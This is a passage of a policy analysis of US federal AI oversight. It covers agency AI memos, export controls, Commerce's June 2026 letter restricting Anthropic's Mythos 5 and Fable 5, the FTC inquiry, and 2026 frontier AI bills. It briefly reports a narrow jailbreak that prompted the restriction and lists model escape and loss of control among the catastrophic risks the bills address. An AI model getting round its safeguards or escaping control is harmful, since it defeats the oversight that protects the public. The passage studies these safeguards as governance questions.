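| Uses that need extra care | Two categories, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" | One category, "high-impact" |
| Testing before use, impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight | Required | Required |
| A way to appeal a harmful decision | Required for rights-impacting uses | Required where appropriate |
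| Separate steps to find and reduce discrimination | Required for rights-impacting uses | Dropped |
| Telling people when AI contributed to a decision against them | Required for rights-impacting uses | Dropped |
| Letting people opt out in favor of a human | Required where practicable | Dropped |
| Waivers | Allowed | Allowed |

The new memo kept most of the 2024 memo's requirements. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the chief AI officer and the risk practices for high-impact uses among the new memo's main requirements. The 2024 memo also allowed waivers, although National Law Review counts them as a key difference between the two.

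The safeguards that disappeared mostly concerned discrimination and agencies' duties to the people they make decisions about. The 2020 act mentions discrimination but only requires the director to identify "best practices" on the subject, so a director who wants to say little about it can probably still comply.

The act would still have required a memorandum if the budget office had withdrawn the old one, but the administration also had its own reasons to want one, so the statute may not fully explain the continuity. The administration was trying to get agencies to use more AI, and an agency with no rules may be slower to buy a system than an agency with light ones. The case shows that a statutory duty can survive a hostile successor who doesn't mind the duty itself, which is a fairly easy test.

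The memos also apply only to the government's own use of AI. They would cover a frontier model that an agency used to decide benefit claims, for example, but they don't require anyone to find out whether the same model could help build a weapon.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 mostly grants power. It lets the president regulate exports, chiefly through the Commerce Department, which keeps a list of controlled items and decides which exports need a license, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Unlike most of the Defense Production Act, the export law has no expiry date. It leaves nearly every choice about what to control to the executive branch.

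Commerce based the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 on this act. The rule limited chip exports and controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The weight controls started at 10^26 training operations, the same threshold as in Biden's reporting duty.

The control on weights was narrower than that figure suggests. It did not cover open-weight models or any closed model less powerful than the best open one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could also send closed weights abroad without a license, except to countries under an arms embargo. The rule would mainly have kept weights away from rivals such as China and set security conditions for storing them overseas.

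Companies were supposed to start complying on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told enforcement staff not to enforce it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

A press release can't repeal a regulation, so the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. In May 2026, in response to a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren, GAO decided that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce had to send to Congress before it could take effect.

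Commerce had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO accepted that agencies have such discretion. It cited the Education Department, which suspended penalties for a year to ease borrowers back into repaying student loans, while payments stayed due and interest kept accruing. Commerce had gone further by treating the whole rule as though it no longer existed, for everyone and with no end date.

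The decision had little practical effect. GAO can't make Commerce enforce anything, and the law firm Pillsbury reported that the department had not said whether it would send the announcement to Congress. Companies still had to weigh the risk of ignoring the rule, even though this administration had told everybody to do so. The government has five years to bring a case under the export statute, so a later administration could in theory have pursued them.

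Commerce formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, as part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a regulation that mainly restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries' data centers. Commerce noted there that the rule "has never been enforced". The rescission also removed the control on model weights, although Commerce kept a few of the chip provisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

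So the regulation formally lasted 22 months but had no effect on anyone who trusted Commerce's announcement that it would not enforce it. Commerce could presumably have repealed the rule in May 2025 by the same quick procedure it used for the November regulation, which took effect on the day it was published, with 60 days for comments afterward. It had little reason to hurry, because the announcement had already achieved what it wanted.

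The November regulation also makes it unclear who is in charge. Congress assigned export controls to Commerce, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's official press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the regulation as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Commerce will be legally responsible if the rule works badly, even though it has told the public that others wrote it.

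### Export licenses for Fable and Mythos

Thirteen months after dropping the rule on model weights, the same department used the same statute to take two frontier models off the market.

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before exporting or transferring Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter.

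The company could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it responded to the letter about exports by switching both models off for everyone.

The export statute lets Commerce privately "inform" a company by letter that it needs a license, as Just Security describes. The department doesn't have to publish the letter, consult the public or treat competitors alike. It normally uses these letters for cases such as a shipment of machine parts to a suspicious buyer.

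The government was apparently concerned about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making this case, argued that other public models could do the same and that such a strict standard would halt new releases across the industry. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether the danger justified the order.

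#### Whether the statute allowed it

The letter was lawful only if the models were items covered by the export rules and letting a foreigner use a model counted as an export, and lawyers doubted both.

Coverage is uncertain because the rules apply to "technology", meaning roughly information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown noted that the letter did not identify any such item. Commerce had previously treated weights and source code as things it could control, but never a model as such.

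Access to Fable was even harder to treat as an export. A user types a question and gets an answer, but never receives the weights or the code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software remotely, without obtaining the underlying code or technology, is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also compares access with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. People can sometimes recover the original source code from object code, but the rules still don't treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

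Commerce's best reply would be to point to *distillation*, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. With enough access, this can transfer part of what the other model's weights contain. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that a particular answer might count as controlled technology if it contained what someone needs to build a controlled item. That would be a reasonable basis for restricting some answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models.

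The letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence agencies in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, to justify a ban that covered Canadians.

The letter's other legal basis, section 4817(b)(1) of the export statute, requires Commerce to control emerging technologies that an interagency process has identified as essential to national security. In July, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. An earlier review may already have covered models of this kind. If not, a court might have asked how Commerce had met that condition.

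Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department lacked this power. The bill is evidence of that but not proof, because legislators sometimes confirm a power an agency already has.

The letter seems to rely on a strained reading of the statute. But judges tend to defer to the executive on national security, so it is hard to say how one would have ruled.

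#### How it ended

No court ruled on the letter, although Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. The government began to relent three days later, when Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 without a license, in a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The exemption covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but it did not apply to Fable.

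Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement and Anthropic's confirmation. Legion LegalTech dropped its suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

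Anthropic brought Fable back with new filters that block more cybersecurity tasks, and warned that some ordinary coding requests would go to an older model for a while. It also promised to give the government access to models and safeguards before release, share information about jailbreaks and misuse, and provide resources for joint research. Fox Business could not determine which of these changes, if any, had persuaded Commerce.

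The government therefore obtained from one company, through private negotiation, something close to what a licensing law might have required. Nobody published a standard that Anthropic had failed or later met. Other developers could learn from the news that Commerce might act, but not what would cause it to.

Kessler seemed comfortable with that. When asked what would make the next company cooperate, he told the committee that developers now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing public rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic made a similar complaint, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

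If officials really had learned that strangers could unlock a powerful hacking tool, waiting for a rule would have been reckless, and the government's approach let Commerce act within days. But the need for speed in an emergency doesn't justify secrecy afterward, and Commerce could have published its reasoning once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

Kessler also said that the bureau relies on the testing institute inside NIST, another part of Commerce, to assess models. That complicates the argument for voluntary testing, because a developer deciding what to show the institute's testers now has a reason to consider that they work in the same department as officials who can punish companies.

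The November regulation on remote access did not settle the question either. It covers access to chips, and Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that it narrows Commerce's older position on remote use but does not entirely overturn it. Commerce could send a similar letter to any developer, and the same doubts would apply.

### A federal assessment of catastrophic risk

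The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed inside the annual defense bill in December 2022, comes closest of the five to covering catastrophic AI risk. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment. The secretary must report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that.

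The research organization RAND wrote the assessment for the department and published it in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. The assessment covered six hazards: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. RAND judged that overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade.

The presidency changed less than three months later. The main task was already finished, so Trump did not need to revoke anything. If the ten years run from the first deadline, the next report is due in December 2033. A ten-year interval may be sensible for supervolcanoes, but it is far too long for AI.

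As a follow-up, the act requires the department to add a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe to the government's emergency plans, and then test it in an exercise. It is unclear how far that work has progressed. The strategy deals with feeding, sheltering and informing people after a disaster has begun. The act does not direct anyone to reduce the chance of an AI disaster, or to respond if the assessment shows that the chance is rising.

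This is still a modest achievement. Without the statute, the government would probably not have commissioned a public document that treats AI alongside nuclear war, and no later president can undo its publication. But a department can comply fully with a duty to describe a risk even if the risk gets worse.

### The White House pandemic office

Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in December 2022, after the failures of the COVID-19 response. The statute establishes the office within the Executive Office of the President, under a director whom the president appoints. The director is supposed to be the president's main adviser on pandemics and to coordinate the departments' work on them. People who worry about diffuse responsibility for AI tend to ask for almost exactly this arrangement, with one office near the president and a named head.

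Biden opened the office in 2023 and chose Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general and physician, to run it. After Trump returned, the staff left, and news reports in 2025 described the office as empty. Gerald Parker, who handled biosecurity on the National Security Council staff, resigned that July. It is unclear whether anyone has worked in the office since then.

Trump could stop the office's work by leaving its jobs unfilled, without asking Congress to abolish it. The statute creates the office and has the president appoint its director, but it provides no substitute if he doesn't. An office like this would still count as surviving in Lewis's data on agencies.

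A statute may not be enough to keep an office running. The pandemic office had one but, by the 2025 accounts, had no staff, evidently because the White House did not want the office or did not get round to staffing it. The AI testing institute kept testing models without a law of its own because the commerce secretary wanted a testing institute.

The institute's location inside NIST probably mattered as well. NIST's permanent employees stay when administrations change, whereas much of the White House staff leaves with the president. An AI office in the White House would have more authority over other departments, but its staff would be easier to remove.

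### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission's main consumer protection power comes from its founding statute, which since 1938 has prohibited "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The commission can demand documents and testimony to find out whether a company has broken the law.

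The commission's use of the statute changed in January 2025, although the text stayed the same. Under Biden, the commission opened an investigation of OpenAI in 2023. In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan told it to review the previous administration's investigations and orders for anything that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December, the commission set aside a 2024 settlement with Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.

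In 2026, after this apparent retreat from AI enforcement, the commission began one of the broadest federal inquiries into AI companies so far. In October it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

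Some of this overlaps with what companies had to report under Biden's order, since both cover safeguards and what happened when they failed. The commission can get this information without a law on frontier models, and a company that refuses can end up in court. Anthropic has said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

The commission's power over deceptive and unfair practices is still poorly suited to catastrophic risk. Deception depends on what a company told its customers. A developer that openly admitted its model could help with a biological attack would have deceived nobody, and a developer that promised little would face less legal risk than one that promised a lot. Unfairness covers more conduct, but the commission would have to show that consumers were likely to be injured. That is difficult for a disaster that is improbable in any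 given year and would mostly hurt people who had never used the product.

The commission was also designed to be somewhat independent of the president, with members from both parties serving fixed terms. Trump fired its two Democratic members in March 2025, and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which answers to the White House. A company that receives a demand can't easily tell whether it comes from an independent regulator or from an administration that is in a dispute with the company.

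### Duties, powers, reports and offices

The five statutes do different kinds of work, and this explains their fate better than the bare fact that Congress passed them.

| Kind of provision | Case | What the law requires or allows | After January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to act | Guidance on agencies' AI use | The budget director must issue and update it | A new memo kept most safeguards |
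| Power to use | Export controls | Commerce may choose what needs a license | One rule shelved; two models restricted for 18 days |
| Power to use | Consumer protection | The commission may investigate and sue | An earlier settlement dropped, then a large new inquiry |
| Report | Catastrophic risk assessment | One report, then another every ten years | Already published; next due around 2033 |
| Office | Pandemic preparedness | An office exists and the president appoints its head | Reportedly empty in 2025 |

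The statutory powers were the most durable and the least predictable. Trump inherited all of them, and his officials used them both to relax Biden's policies and to go further against a developer than Biden had. Neither export law nor consumer protection law amounts to a federal duty to monitor frontier models.

The duty to issue guidance held up better than the pandemic office did. One likely reason is that the guidance has a deadline and readers. Thousands of officials need to know which rules apply when they buy software, and they would notice if the guidance were missing, whereas an empty pandemic office affects few people until there is a pandemic.

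The same would probably be true of an office for catastrophic AI risk. In a quiet year, nobody outside the government would have much reason to check whether its director had been replaced, unless the law also required the office to regularly produce something that other people relied on.

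## The 2026 bills in Congress and the dispute over state laws

Several bills in the 119th Congress would give a federal AI office regular work that outsiders could check. None had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress has not passed will expire when its term ends on January 3, 2027.

Two of the main bills would only write the institute into law, as the 2024 bills would have done. Others would also impose duties on the companies that build frontier models, and the most developed of these would override some state laws in return. The table compares five proposals. The Great American AI Act was a discussion draft that its sponsors replaced in July with the FRONTIER Act.

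| | Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible body | The institute | The institute | The institute | A new under secretary of commerce; the commerce secretary for stop orders | The Energy Department |
| Duties on government | Develop voluntary standards and testbeds | Evaluate frontier systems; report yearly to Congress | Evaluate AI systems; license auditors; report yearly | Write rules; license outside assessors; report stop orders to Congress | Run a testing program; propose permanent rules |
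| Duties on developers | None | None | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | Similar duties, in three tiers | Take part in the testing program |
| Power to demand information | None | None | Yes, mostly through auditors | Yes, through reports and assessors | Yes, including model weights |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, if a developer does not comply |
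| Money | No figure in the sponsors' summary | $20 million a year | $100 million a year, plus fees | No set amount | No set amount |
| Sunset | None in the sponsors' summary | Five years | Three years | None | Seven years |
| Preemption | None in the sponsors' summary | None | State laws on model development, for three years | State rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | None |
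| Status | Introduced February 2026; not law | Approved by House Science in June 2026; not law | Replaced in July 2026 | Introduced July 2026; not law | Introduced September 2025; not law |

### Bills that only authorize the institute

Todd Young and Maria Cantwell adapted their 2024 bill to a Republican government. The new version reflects Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the institute, according to Young's office (*Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). The institute would develop voluntary standards, benchmarks and evaluations. The bill would also set up testbeds with the national laboratories and prize competitions, some on subjects far from AI safety, such as ship propulsion and fentanyl detection.

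The House bill has moved further. The Science Committee approved the bill, Jay Obernolte's, on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The June 16 text, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require the commerce secretary to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST within 60 days. This would be the institute's fourth name, and its initials would again be CAISI.

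The director "shall" evaluate frontier systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries. This is an improvement on the 2024 House bill, which left model evaluation optional. But developers would still decide whether to share unreleased models, and the director could satisfy the duty by testing only models that anyone can buy. The director "may" publish the results but would not have to, so the institute could lawfully publish as little as it has in 2026.

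Two other provisions address problems the institute has now. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. A commerce secretary who disliked a finding could not legally exclude the director from the interagency process, although a president could still hold the important discussions outside it.

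Like the 2024 House bill, this one would bar every level of government from using information that a company volunteers about an activity to regulate that activity. After the Fable episode, that might make developers less afraid to show the institute a dangerous flaw. But officials who learned of a serious danger this way might have to find the same evidence elsewhere before they could act.

The $20 million a year is double the institute's current funding and about a fifth of what Obernolte has said it needs. The bill would only authorize the money, so appropriators could provide less. The authorization covers six fiscal years, 2027 through 2032, but the center would end five years after the bill became law.

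### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill that preempted state AI laws, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her. They released their draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in early June.

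The draft authorized $100 million a year for the institute for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. It also let the director collect fees from auditors and large developers and spend them "without further appropriation", which would have given the institute some income outside the appropriations committees' control. The draft listed 27 duties for the director, including licensing the auditors of frontier developers and keeping a list of occupations that should have priority for AI training. With so many duties, an office that small could easily have spent its time on the less important ones.

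Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and have a licensed auditor review their work twice a year. They and somewhat smaller developers would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a theft of model weights or a loss of control. Violations would have carried penalties of up to $1 million a day.

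Almost all of this, including the institute's legal existence, would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. The main exception was whistleblower protection, which had no end date. Developers would have had a year to publish their first plans and retain auditors, so those duties would have applied for only about two years.

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more members from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, described in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

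- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model it deploys and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety plan, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also retain a licensed outside organization to assess continuously whether its safety measures are good enough.

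The last duty goes beyond checking whether a company has kept its own promises. The outside organization could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary.

Under the proposed *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), safety measures would be good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Regulators often weigh costs against benefits, but here the estimates of both benefit and risk are guesses. An assessor who expected a model to cure several diseases could accept a considerable chance of disaster.

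The tiers also leave a gap, because a company counts as large only if it passes both the revenue and spending tests. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on training and sold nothing would not need a safety plan or an audit. If it never deployed a model, it would have to do little beyond reporting incidents, even though a model can escape control or leak before anyone buys access to it.

The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising them makes sense when 10^26 operations become cheap and the law starts to cover small companies with harmless models. But if better training methods made a dangerous model possible with only 10^25 operations, the under secretary would have to ask Congress for a new law.

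The July bill doesn't specify funding for any of this work. It also replaces the institute's director with a new under secretary, who would have to issue three sets of rules within 180 days. After Biden's 2023 order, Commerce took more than ten months to propose a single, much simpler reporting rule.

### A legal way to stop a model

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight,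 or by escaping control.

The process would work like this:

1. The secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It lasts up to 45 days, and during that time no court can block it except on constitutional grounds.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
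4. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding, and the developer can challenge it in federal court in Washington, D.C.

Congress would get a copy of each order within three days, and the secretary would have to publish final orders with sensitive parts removed. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

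Section 8 is much closer to the "transparent, fair, clear" process Anthropic asked for in June than the letter Howard Lutnick sent the company. Under section 8, Lutnick would have had to describe the danger, state what would end the restriction and tell Congress that week. LawAI also thinks the government's reliance on old powers, with no due process for the company, is a serious problem that legislation should fix quickly.

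The bill would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That wording might not prevent another Fable letter. Officials could say they were restricting exports for a different reason, to keep a model from a foreign adversary, and a court would then have to decide whether an imminent catastrophic risk was a "substantial part" of their real reason.

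### Two other ways to bind developers

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a more demanding bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. Under the bill, the Energy Department would run a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed for its tests, including code, training data and weights. Deploying a model without complying would be illegal, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

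Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would make cooperation with the government a condition of deployment, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let a developer release a model unless the secretary stepped in. The Energy Department is a sensible place for classified tests because it already has nuclear expertise, secure laboratories and large computers. But the bill would require developers only to take part in the program, not to have their models pass, so Congress would still have to decide what should happen when a developer cooperated fully and the results were alarming. The department would have about a year to propose a permanent system.

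Anthropic confidentially circulated its own, lighter draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would not require outside evaluators to have a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

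Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and on those two points they seem right. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary acts first and the company contests the order afterward. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge while the model was still running. That protects companies from arbitrary officials, and Anthropic has reason to care about this protection. But a delay of a few days could matter a great deal if the model was helping someone attack a power grid.

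The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### What California and New York already require

While Congress debated, states passed binding laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The larger companies have to:

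- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it
- publish their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company

All covered developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone could die or suffer serious injury. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

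New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, applies from January 1, 2027. State lawmakers amended it in early 2026 to bring it close to California's law, and they dropped an earlier ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, which is less time than California allows. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

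The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois lawmakers passed a third frontier bill, SB 315, shortly before the June draft appeared.

California and New York can't use these laws to order a company to stop training or releasing a model, but both states have more binding law on catastrophic AI risk than the federal government does. California requires large developers to publish a safety plan regardless of who is president, while the companies that signed Trump's accord in September have no comparable obligation to the White House.

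### Why an order cannot displace state law

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order to limit state AI laws he considered burdensome, without waiting for Congress. California had the most to lose, because it has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

The order told the attorney general to form a task force to sue states, and told the Commerce Department to list onerous state laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. Two independent agencies, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, were to consider federal standards that might override state rules. The order did not declare any state law void. Trump also told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws, which suggests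 that the White House knew the order could not do that on its own.

*Preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law, comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. The clause ranks the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law but does not mention presidential orders. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice, and Texas refused. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the president could not bind Texas courts this way without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

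A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law with a regulation, but only within the powers Congress has given it. No statute clearly gives the Federal Communications Commission or the Federal Trade Commission power over how companies develop frontier models. Courts blocked Trump's order on sanctuary cities because Congress had not authorized him to withhold the money, and withholding money from states over their AI laws raises the same problem.

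The lawsuits are the most serious threat to state laws. The government or a company can ask a judge to strike down a state law because it conflicts with an existing federal statute, restricts speech or burdens interstate commerce too heavily. The commerce argument has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A speech challenge might do better against a law that forces companies to publish their views on risk.

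The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has contested every federal preemption move since the order. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). EPIC is right that the order itself cannot erase them, but an agency could if Congress clearly delegated that power to it. The order can also discourage states from passing new laws, even if all its legal theories fail.

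### Preemption as the price of a federal law

Congress can override state laws, which the president can't do by executive order, and that power has become the main bargaining point between the two sides. Trump's officials and much of the industry want relief from differing state rules, while most Democrats want binding duties on developers. A bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so neither party can get what it wants alone.

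Republicans first sought preemption without offering federal duties in exchange. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again that November. Their effort to add it to the annual defense bill failed the same month Trump signed his order.

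Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would instead have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate what happens after a model is deployed. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law on disclosing training data. The newspaper also reported that the states' frontier laws would survive.

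The wording made that hard to rely on. A state law that tells a developer how to assess a model before release looks very much like a law regulating development, and companies would probably have asked a court to rule that it was one.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing obligations on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. States would keep their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI, according to a release from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The consumer group Public Knowledge then endorsed the bill because a change to the bill met the group's central concern.

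Preemption became narrower between June and July, but the narrower version directly covers state laws on catastrophic risk, and it no longer expires. The July bill is a clear improvement for someone worried mainly about chatbots and children, but someone worried about engineered pandemics has to decide whether the new federal duties are worth more than the state laws they would replace.

On paper, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, goes further than California's SB 53, which does not require outside audits or ongoing assessment, or create any power to stop a model. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date but still wanted improvements. The bill leaves out the June draft's whistleblower protections, but California's would probably remain, since whistleblowing is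 not one of the three subjects the bill would preempt.

### The case for one national rule, and the case for keeping state duties

According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the June draft would "elevate" the leading state laws to nationwide standards, extending their protections to everyone. A company's safety plan affects people in Ohio as much as people in California, but Ohioans have no say over what California's legislature requires.

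The federal government also has classified information about biological weapons and foreign hackers. A state emergency office has no access to it, so the office may not understand the most important part of an incident report. It can't negotiate with other countries about frontier models either.

The objection to a patchwork of state laws is less convincing for frontier AI. Only a few companies train models at this scale, and they can afford lawyers to handle several sets of rules. The California and New York laws and the June draft also use similar definitions, and a developer could write one safety plan that met nearly all of their requirements. California's SB 53 lets the state's emergency office accept equivalent federal incident reports in place of state ones. The objection would be stronger if a dozen states each required their own audits.

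Supporters of state duties worry that Congress will set a maximum standard where states had set minimum ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation warned of a "generational mistake". A state with a minimum standard can add to it after an accident. Once Congress has preempted the subject, every state has to wait for Congress, which has not yet passed a law on frontier models.

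The worry has some merit, because a future Commerce Department could decline to enforce the FRONTIER Act, as the department did with the AI Diffusion Rule, while the state laws remained preempted. The sponsors partly anticipated this. Their bill would let state attorneys general sign up to receive developers' reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day, so a hostile commerce secretary could not stop enforcement alone.

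But state attorneys general would be enforcing federal standards, and they would have little to enforce if the under secretary wrote weak minimum requirements for safety plans or raised the thresholds until few companies qualified. It might be better to make preemption depend on federal performance. For example, state laws could come back into force if Commerce missed its deadline for the rules or suspended enforcement.

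Some opposition to preemption comes from the right. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner, and grassroots activists on both left and right want far-reaching state rules. A bill that includes preemption may therefore lose some Republican votes as well as Democratic ones.

### The end of this Congress and the start of the next
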